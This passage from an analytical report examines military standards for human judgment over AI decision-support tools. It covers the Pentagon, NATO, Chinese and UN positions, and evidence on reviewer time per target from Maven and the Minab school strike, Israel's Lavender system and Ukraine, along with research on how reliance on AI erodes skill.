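The protocol also requires states to review the legality of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Rosen and Anderson-Samways want such reviews to be mandatory for decision-support systems. A review might catch a tool that routinely underestimates civilian harm. It would do little to prevent poor command decisions, because a plan that sends a brigade into a trap or a mobilisation that frightens a neighbouring state can be lawful.

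The ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 apply to AI in general. They require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", so the word "appropriate", which the directive leaves undefined, also applies to decision support. A 2021 memo added six tenets for responsible AI, stressing oversight, verification and monitoring.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey on how people follow the tenets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements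 were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot show how common these problems are. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse. The division that helps teach the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

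### Does the standard require experience?

The directive requires trained operators but sets no minimum rank, length of service or combat record. Of the four kinds of experience, it mainly covers familiarity with a particular system and some of the technical knowledge behind it. It assumes that commanders have the authority to use force, and leaves the services that promote them to judge whether they have enough experience.

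If the United States had to expand its army as quickly as Ukraine did after 2022, it might put captains who had never led anything larger than a company in charge of battalions after short courses. The army could still comply fully with Directive 3000.09 if these captains and their operators completed the required training on each weapon.

The contrast in Foreign Affairs is therefore more between the two officer corps than between the two countries' rules. The PLA's public position also reserves the final decision for a human commander, so on paper an inexperienced officer who approves a machine's plan could meet either country's requirements. The US text does, however, give far more public detail about testing and training than anything China is known to have published.

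A rule requiring experience, such as ten years of service, would be easy to verify but would measure judgment poorly, since an officer can spend all ten years in scripted exercises. It would also exclude people like the cadets who resisted wrong AI advice better than civilians did. A better rule would test whether officers can find faults in a machine's plan. The directive's certification process could include such a test, but the directive does not require one.

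### British, NATO and Chinese positions

Britain's policy is broader. Its 2022 statement on defence AI covers AI-enabled systems generally, so it applies to decision support. It requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and it opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The requirement to understand the system suits an officer reading a machine's plan better than anything in the American directive, but it leaves the ministry to decide how much understanding is appropriate at each rank, such as major or general.

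NATO adopted six principles for responsible military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and clear human responsibility. They also cover more than weapons. But they are a political commitment, and NATO has no inspectors to ask officers why they accepted an AI system's recommendation.

China told the UN talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and one of their defining features was that nobody could stop them once they had started. A weapon with an off switch would not meet that definition, nor would any system that only gives advice. PLA Daily's statements about human commanders also cover planning software, but they are not a published set of duties against which an officer could be assessed.

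### The Geneva talks

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Drafts that its expert group discussed in 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapons. The word "control" matters because a person might judge a situation correctly before activating a weapon, then be unable to stop it when the situation changes. The drafts dealt with systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, so software that only recommends would again fall outside them.

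The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. As summarised in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), its proposal would ban those whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The ICRC has argued in earlier papers that AI should support human decisions in war and not replace them, but that advice is not part of the proposed bans.

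The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate such a treaty. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains that the conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

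UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement because a binding treaty remains possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both have a point, because the convention now has a deadline and a mandate to produce a text, which it lacked after more than ten years of discussion, but states have not agreed that the text will be binding. A month earlier, in the General Assembly's First Committee, where no state has a veto, 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument.

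The table sets these standards side by side.

| Standard | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? | What the person must know or do | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US Defense Department | Only as part of a weapon system | Complete certified training and understand the weapon's limits | Hardly, as the reviews are not public |
| Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | Teams building AI for the department, by memo | Yes | Verify and monitor the system | Partly, through GAO |
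| Law of armed conflict | All parties to a conflict | Yes, when it informs an attack | Verify the target and weigh harm to civilians | Sometimes, after an attack |
| British policy, 2022 | British defence ministry | Yes | Understand the system and its outputs as far as the role requires | Little |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Members, politically | Yes | Use judgment and care, and accept responsibility | No inspections |
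| China's stated positions | The PLA, by official statement | In PLA Daily, but not in the UN papers | Make the final decision | No |
| ICRC treaty proposal | Nobody yet | No | Supervise the weapon and be able to stop it | Depends on the treaty |
| CCW drafts | Nobody yet | No | Exercise judgment and control suited to the context | Undecided |

The standards that cover decision support are mostly broad principles, while the one with detailed requirements for testing and training covers weapons. Only the law of armed conflict both binds every military in the table and applies to advisory software, but it governs attacks, not the quality of a forecast or plan.

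### The January 2026 strategy and the order to revise the directive

American policy moved towards faster adoption of AI in 2026. A Pentagon strategy memo in January said the department would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", KJZZ reports. Agent Network launched in June. The strategy did not abolish Directive 3000.09, since President Trump ordered an update to the directive five months after the memo.

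He did so on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In the week of the deadline, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI mandate*, was still urging the department to make human control a built-in requirement instead of focusing on definitions. The January 2023 text therefore remains the safest basis for comparison, though a later version may exist.

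The order has opened a debate about scope. The directive's 2023 text requires rigorous testing of weapons that incorporate AI, but it does not cover the use or testing of AI that advises a commander without belonging to a weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore too sweeping when it reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

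The memorandum may affect decision support more through its other provisions. It applies to AI throughout the national security agencies, which must use systems that are reliable and that people can monitor and correct. It holds commanders accountable for civil liberties and privacy, and it orders a new policy for governing AI in national security systems. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must create a curriculum on what current AI can and cannot do. This could help officers recognise a model's typical mistakes, but it would not teach them to plan a battle. The memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

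Military doctrine appears to be moving towards less human involvement. In April, the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision of the rules for choosing targets, which Bloomberg reviewed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report. The revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

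Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice. An AI system that selected and attacked targets while a person watched would be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, and most offensive uses would need senior review. If the AI only started a search and recommended a strike, it could remain outside the directive. The revised doctrine recognises a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

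Congress has done more about reporting and organisation than about defining human judgment. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 covers notification of waivers under the directive and adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on autonomous weapons, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA's database of AI laws. The Senate committee's bill for the following year would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and career fields, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Trained specialists might use such systems better, but the proposal does not specify how much of a decision they must make themselves.

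### Is a flexible standard too vague to enforce?

The vagueness is partly deliberate. A 2021 Congressional Research Service report, cited by E-International Relations, found that the Pentagon wrote the standard to leave flexibility about what counts as appropriate for a given weapon and situation. This flexibility makes sense because a warship's crew may have 40 seconds to stop a missile, while a staff may have two days to plan a strike on a bridge. A rule that required ten minutes of study for each target would keep the crew from stopping the missile in time. But if the rule only required someone to watch the screen and be ready to intervene, the staff could approve the strike after a glance.

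Supporters can also point to the procedures that accompany the phrase. Breaking Defense reports that advocates and experts welcomed the 2023 revision because its flowchart and working group help officials get through a review. An official who must verify training, test results and a monitoring plan has specific things to check, even if nobody has defined the ideal amount of judgment.

Critics object that the Pentagon both interprets the standard and decides whether it has complied. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the phrase recognises the value of human judgment, but criticised the department for leaving it ambiguous in the revision. The Arms Control Association also noted that the revision did not clarify it. Under such a standard, the Army could have defended its automatic default for Patriot, and the Navy its more manual approach to Aegis, as appropriate to their different missions.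 Both may have been right, but a standard that accepts both approaches needs a further test to identify a crew that checks too little.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have rejected a weapon for allowing too little human judgment, or how much judgment they accepted as enough. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. As the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out, it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

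An officer's signature would be much easier to check than his judgment, but it may prove very little, because an auditor could see that he pressed "approve" 240 times without knowing whether he would have rejected a bad target. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

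The better compromise is to let requirements differ between systems but make each program write down its own before the system is used. For the brigade's ranking software, the document could name the officer who reviews the list, set a minimum review time per target, and require the officer to consult a second source. It could also set the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch in exercises. A missile defence system would have different numbers. Auditors could then compare a unit's practice with its own standard, even if the details stayed classified.

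The senior review of autonomous weapons already comes fairly close to this, because officials must verify specific conditions before fielding. The directive requires no equivalent review for planning software, so the headquarters using it may have to decide how much checking is appropriate. A commander who cannot judge a machine's plan is also poorly equipped to decide how closely his staff should examine it.

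## How much human judgment is exercised in AI-assisted operations?

Militaries that use AI to find targets say that people make the final decision, but they publish very little about what those people do before approving a strike. Most of the evidence comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Their accounts suggest that some Israeli reviewers in Gaza barely checked the software's output, and that some American staff in the 2026 war with Iran expected the software to do part of the checking. Almost all the evidence concerns targeting, because outsiders can investigate a strike afterwards, whereas a commander who accepts a poor forecast usually leaves no public record.

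### What would show that a reviewer used judgment

Suppose software proposes a strike on a warehouse that it lists as a missile store, and an officer has to approve or reject it. He needs enough time to examine the proposal. He also needs information from a different source, perhaps a photograph taken yesterday, because he would learn nothing new by rereading the database entry that the software used. He must know enough to interpret the photograph, for example that a missile store usually has wide doors and a guarded fence. If he rejects the strike, it must not go ahead, and his career should not suffer. His headquarters should also record each refusal and the reason for it, so that someone else can check whether he ever rejects a proposal.

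A refusal rate alone shows little about how well reviewers catch errors. Reviewers who reject 1 percent of proposals may be catching every error if the system is wrong 1 percent of the time, but at most one in ten if it is wrong 10 percent of the time. An auditor also needs to know the system's error rate and how many of the rejected proposals were sound.

Witnesses made a similar point on 16 September 2026 at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a bipartisan group of House members and cannot pass laws. Oliverio reports testimony that an approval button does not demonstrate human control. This was expert opinion, not the result of an investigation.

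### Minutes per target

Ten people each working a 12-hour shift have 7,200 minutes between them. If they review 1,000 proposed targets, they have 7.2 minutes for each. At 5,000 targets, they have about 86 seconds for each. These figures assume no meal breaks, and if two people have to examine every target, each has half as long.

A commentary in War on the Rocks also gets 86 seconds by dividing 24 hours by the 1,000 strikes widely reported for one day of the Iran war. This figure measures the campaign's pace, not how long anyone looked at a target, because many people worked at the same time and staffs had prepared targets before the war began.

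A staff can spend more time on some targets than on others. With 1,000 targets, the ten reviewers could spend two minutes on each of 900 that look straightforward and still have 54 minutes for each of the other 100. With 5,000 targets, spending two minutes on each of 4,500 straightforward ones would take 9,000 minutes, more than the ten reviewers have between them in the whole shift.

Sorting targets this way also works only if difficult cases look difficult. A site that the military's database has listed for years as an enemy compound looks easy, so it would probably get two minutes even on a quiet day.

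### Maven and the claim of 20 people for 2,000

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture for commanders and their staffs. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the corps used it to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every American combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a function such as transport) had licences for it.

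The figure of 20 people for 2,000 measures labour saved. It does not measure accuracy or how many of the 2,000 had exercised judgment. Some of their work was certainly clerical. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. A headquarters loses little judgment when software takes over that job. However, people who copy entries by hand occasionally notice errors, and 1,980 fewer people see the data.

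The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Lyngaas's sources said tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, also said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. He added that AI could reduce work that takes hours or even days to seconds. Both men were describing who has the authority to decide, and did not say how long reviewers spent on a target or what else they looked at.

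*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that staff in earlier conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, partly because they had to assess how each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes, according to people involved in a Pentagon inquiry. If they are right, the software had taken over some of the assessment as well as the copying.

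### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some reports give higher totals.

The best-supported claims are that the United States was responsible for the strike and that its intelligence was outdated. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible and that old targeting data might have led to the strike. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the likely cause was an intelligence error on the target list. Both newspapers relied on people familiar with the findings. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility.

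Satellite images support the explanation. The site had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from it, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch. According to Bloomberg, an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The old classification stayed in the database and went into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

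In a separate inquiry, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That standard is lower than a criminal court would require, and the mission's report is not binding.

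The evidence about AI is weaker. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Both accounts could be true, since a program can work as designed while its users expect it to perform a check it was not built to do.

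Some commentators attribute more to AI than this evidence supports, and others less. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis published before officials described the reliance on Maven, judged Claude unlikely to have been the main cause and considered human error the key factor. In an October letter to President Trump, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the strike as an example of AI misuse, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They raised the "faulty advice of an AI chatbot" only as a possibility that Americans had a right to know about. No published finding shows that a chatbot picked out the school.

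An outdated record can mislead a staff that has no AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and American officials explained that their databases still had the embassy at its old address. The belief that software would detect such a mistake may be new in Minab. If the procedure relied on that belief, it was a case of over-automation, because it gave Maven a checking role that nobody had shown it could perform reliably.

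More time alone might not have saved the school. A reviewer who spent an hour studying the database entry would still have found the same false classification. A recent satellite image could have shown him a playground within a minute. That independent information existed but was not used in the decision.

Objections may not have been enough to stop the strike either. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. If this is accurate, some people exercised judgment but lacked the authority to make officials act on it.

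The Pentagon's full report could settle some of these questions. Officials said investigators had nearly finished it months ago. But in October, the department's leaders intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim.

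### The people whose job was to object

Before the war, the Pentagon had dismantled much of the staff that might have questioned such a target. In May, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) published an evaluation of the department's plan to reduce civilian harm. The August 2022 plan contains 133 actions under 11 objectives. Some bear directly on human judgment, such as training officers to recognise their own biases and using "red teams", groups that independently challenge a plan to keep staff from misidentifying a target.

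By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre that supports this work. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm, many specialists left, and the steering committee had not met since December 2024. By the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025, none of the 11 objectives was fully complete.

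The inspector general concluded that the department may be failing to comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The cuts were only part of the problem, since hiring had been slow from the beginning and the steering committee took until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each action. The Joint Staff disputed parts of the evaluation and maintained that the department still met its legal duties. The inspector general lists both its recommendations as unresolved.

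The inspector general found that most American combatant commands have not carried out strikes recently, so their staffs have less practice in preventing civilian harm and fewer rules to follow. The inspector general wanted them to receive standard training on bias and common rules for positively identifying a target. All of these commands now have Maven licences.

Centcom had more practice than most, but officials told Bloomberg that its civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site. Reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and Bloomberg could not establish whether one would have raised doubts about the school. However, the database lacked an independent source such as a specialist who maps the schools and hospitals around a target.

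The Pentagon has also been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm, while cutting the staff who make them, according to The Intercept (2026). The assistant might help a small team get through more cases, but the department scrapped its database of harm records at the same time, which will make it harder to test the assistant against past incidents.

### Lavender and the Gospel

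The shortest reported review times come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published six intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. The officers said it rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly making sure it was a man, and handled dozens a day.

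According to the same account, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Confirming that a target is a man catches an error only when the software has selected a woman. It cannot show whether a man is a fighter, so spending 20 minutes on the check instead of 20 seconds would hardly have helped.

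Officers may have had time for longer reviews. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 60 targets finishes in 20 minutes, while a 12-hour shift would allow 12 minutes for each. He may have had many other duties, but this gap suggests that his superiors considered a quick look sufficient.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law. The two accounts differ partly because the army described its rules, while the officers described what they did in a particular period. The rules do not prove that analysts carried out independent examinations, and the testimony of six anonymous officers cannot show how every unit worked. The army could answer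 much of the criticism by publishing how many of Lavender's suggestions its analysts rejected.

The Gospel is a separate system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. He did not say how many of the rest a person had judged unsuitable and how many the air force lacked the aircraft to strike, so the figure does not show how carefully people reviewed the targets. The 20-second figure concerns Lavender, so it is not evidence of how long analysts spend on the Gospel's recommendations.

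### Ukraine

Ukraine's best-known system, Delta, puts drone video, satellite images and reports from units on a shared digital map. The drone crew, the officer in the command post and the artillery can all see a tank at the same time. Otherwise, a scout who spots one has to radio its position through several headquarters, each marking it on its own map. Oliverio reports that a witness at the September hearing said AI had helped cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

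Much of the time saved this way was previously spent waiting, so the officer who decides need not think any faster. He can often watch live video of the target, which is a better check than an old database entry, and he usually sees within minutes whether the shot hit a real tank or a decoy. Few other commanders get feedback that quickly. Video helps less when the target is a building, because a camera outside cannot show who is inside.

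Who approves a strike depends on the weapon. For artillery, it is usually an officer in a command post. For a small attack drone, it may be the pilot. If jamming cuts the connection over the last few hundred metres, some drones use software to keep following the target the pilot chose, so the pilot exercises no judgment during the final part of the attack. Ukraine has published little about which ranks may approve which targets or how often they refuse, so descriptions of the usual practice don't show how carefully people follow it.

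### What remains unpublished

None of these militaries has published the ranks, years of service or training of the people who review AI-generated targets. The 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps could have been veteran targeting officers or recent graduates. The missing information matters because reviewers who are less skilled at a task tend to miss more of a machine's errors, as the experiments with radiologists showed.

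There are also no public figures for how many of Maven's recommendations American staff rejected in the Iran war, how often a superior overruled a rejection, or how many strikes hit something other than what the target list described. Reporters learned about Minab because so many children died there. A missile that destroyed an empty warehouse by mistake would probably have attracted no attention, so the errors that become public are a poor guide to the total.

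Some of these numbers may not exist, because a unit that does not monitor its software has no error rate to publish. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials in the GAO survey had identified risks in using their AI systems in operations, but some did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems afterwards.

Democratic lawmakers wrote to the Pentagon in September about possibly faulty AI-assisted operations, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests questions about AI targeting for legislators to ask defence officials. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, said there was no reason to believe that AI had been involved in targeting in Iran, but that she needed to "know that for a fact", as the Iranian outlet ABNA24 quoted her in *US senator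 calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*. In October she cited Bloomberg's report on the strike when she demanded the Minab findings. If a senator with oversight of the Pentagon has to rely on the press, outsiders will find it much harder to learn how a PLA headquarters reviews a machine's advice.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew which kinds of targets reviewers tend to reject could disguise other targets to resemble them. But the enemy would learn very little from an annual figure, such as the share of proposals that reviewers rejected.

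### The case that AI frees time for judgment

Military officials argue that software can leave people more time to think. Suppose, for example, that each target takes a person 36 minutes, with 30 spent collecting and copying information and six spent judging it. Ten people can then handle 200 targets in a 12-hour shift. Now suppose software cuts the collecting and copying to two minutes per target.

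| Targets per shift | Minutes per target | Left for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 200, before the software | 36 | 6 minutes |
| 200 | 36 | 34 minutes |
| 900 | 8 | 6 minutes |
| 3,000 | 2.4 | 24 seconds |

The same software can leave more than five times as much time for judgment or almost none, depending on how many targets the command asks for. In Iran, the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and officials told Bloomberg that this order left less time to finalise targets. At least some of the time the software saved therefore went into striking more targets. The military reason was that planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a slower attack might have led to American deaths.

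Supporters also point out that people make terrible mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the Belgrade embassy and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and note that software doesn't need sleep or suffer from stress. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. These cases show that human review could be much better, but not that AI would improve it. After Minab, the comparison looks less favourable to AI.

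The most direct evidence that software can reduce errors comes from a function that Palantir added to Maven after the school strike. It re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The idea is promising because a program can compare the date of a database entry with newer images of every site on a list, which no small team could do in a night. But the claim comes from one unnamed source, with no figures for missed errors or false alarms. The function could also encourage the belief that caused trouble before, that Maven will notice whatever is wrong.

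The War on the Rocks commentary goes further and proposes using AI as a permanent red team that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic objections. Nobody has published a trial of this, but it would address the tendency of hurried reviewers to look for reasons to approve.

Andrew Moore, Centcom's first adviser on AI, has described how AI can reinforce a suspicion that may be wrong, according to Iran's Young Journalists Club, a state news outlet hostile to the American military. A soldier suspects a house because a black pickup truck is parked nearby, and he asks an AI system for supporting evidence. Within seconds it returns 15,000 items that seem to confirm his suspicion, but the house may still be the wrong one. None of the items is invented, but many may come from a single original report. Moore argues that AI's speed should give people more time for judgment, and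 he wants officers to be able to trace the evidence and consult independent sources before they decide. The soldier could also ask the system for evidence that the house is an ordinary home. That would take only a few more seconds, but he would then need to know which items on two long lists mattered.

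## How can officers gain judgment while they rely on AI?

Junior staff officers learn to plan by drafting estimates, movement tables and courses of action, which more experienced officers correct. Decision-support software now does this drafting. A command short of experienced officers can use the software to get better plans this year, but its captains then get less practice. Some of those captains will command battalions and brigades in ten or fifteen years, so the command may prolong the shortage that led it to buy the software.

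Suppose a captain serves two years on a staff that makes one plan a week, or about 100 plans. If software drafts nine out of ten, he drafts ten himself and reviews the other 90. The effect on his judgment depends on how much he learns from reviewing. He might pick up good habits from seeing better plans than his predecessors did, or he might approve the plans without working out why the reserve is where it is.

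Junior people can also lose practice without choosing to. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research on surgical robots, which let an expert surgeon control an operation from a console. The surgeon needed less help from trainees, so the trainees took part less. Similarly, a colonel who can get several courses of action from a machine in a minute has little reason to wait for a lieutenant to draft one.

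### Skill lost and skill never formed

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced Polish doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found adenomas 28.4 percent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterward. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this 2025 result as a signal that needs confirming, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

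A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The seven inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last figures were practically the same. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly.

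Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors lost skill only temporarily, since they were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their skill. But the Norwegian trial could easily have missed a real loss. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the margin of error allows for a final detection rate from about 27 to 39 percent. The inexperienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice by then, so one might have expected some improvement.

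Colonoscopy is more like searching drone video for vehicles than like planning an attack. An image analyst who has worked with AI for a year may need time to readjust when the AI fails. The two studies provide much less evidence about a captain who never learned to plan.

Experiments on learning come closer to his situation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let some use a chatbot, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, those who had used the chatbot got 57 percent right and the others 74 percent. But the researchers had unintentionally excluded more weak participants from the group without the chatbot. When they corrected this in a larger experiment, the gap shrank, with scores of 71 and 77 percent.

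In the larger experiment, people who mainly asked the chatbot for answers later got 65 percent right, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the hint group may have been more motivated to begin with. The session lasted about 15 minutes and covered school arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about officers on a two-year staff posting.

A longer trial in schools had a similar result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes about 1,000 pupils who practised mathematics, some of them with a standard GPT-4 chatbot. The chatbot raised its users' practice marks by 48 percent but lowered their marks by 17 percent in a later exam without AI. Yao adds that a version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice without lowering exam marks.

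Programming is a better comparison with staff work because programmers have to build something with many connected parts and find out why it fails. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a task with an unfamiliar programming library. Anthropic, the AI company that published the results, reports that engineers with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The engineers with the assistant were not significantly faster.

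The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. This is the most worrying result for a military staff, because an officer supervising a planning tool needs above all to notice errors in its plans. Anthropic suspects that the engineers without AI learned from making and fixing more mistakes. Engineers who had the AI write or fix the code scored below 40 percent on average, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65 percent or more. Each group had only 12 people, who had chosen their own approach, and nobody retested them months later.

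The closest comparison with officers is a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers by David Autor and colleagues, summarised by Yao. Lawyers drafted better documents with AI. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group, but junior lawyers on average did not. More of these juniors did very well than in the control group, and more did badly. The researchers interpreted this as AI speeding up learning for some and replacing it for others. If captains divide in the same way, a force could not tell from their AI-assisted work which of them were learning.

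Using AI doesn't always make people worse at working without it. Yao also cites a study of call centre workers who had used an AI assistant. When the assistant was down, they still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. They had many short conversations and could soon tell whether an answer had worked. A planning staff gets much less feedback, so its officers are less likely to learn just by using AI.

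### AI as an opponent

AI can also give officers more practice. A field exercise between two battalions needs land, fuel, umpires and several days, but a commander can fight a simulated battalion twice in one day. This may be the most useful thing AI offers an army that has been at peace since 1979.

Chess is an early example of people training with AI. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied more than 20,000 players from the 1970s and 1980s, when chess computers were spreading, and found that access to one improved their play. Yao puts the gain at roughly 11 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. After one year the effect is small, and a player could expect to score about 52 percent against a former equal. If the gain continued for five years, that would rise to about 58 percent. Lower-rated players gained most, and players at world-champion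 level did not improve.

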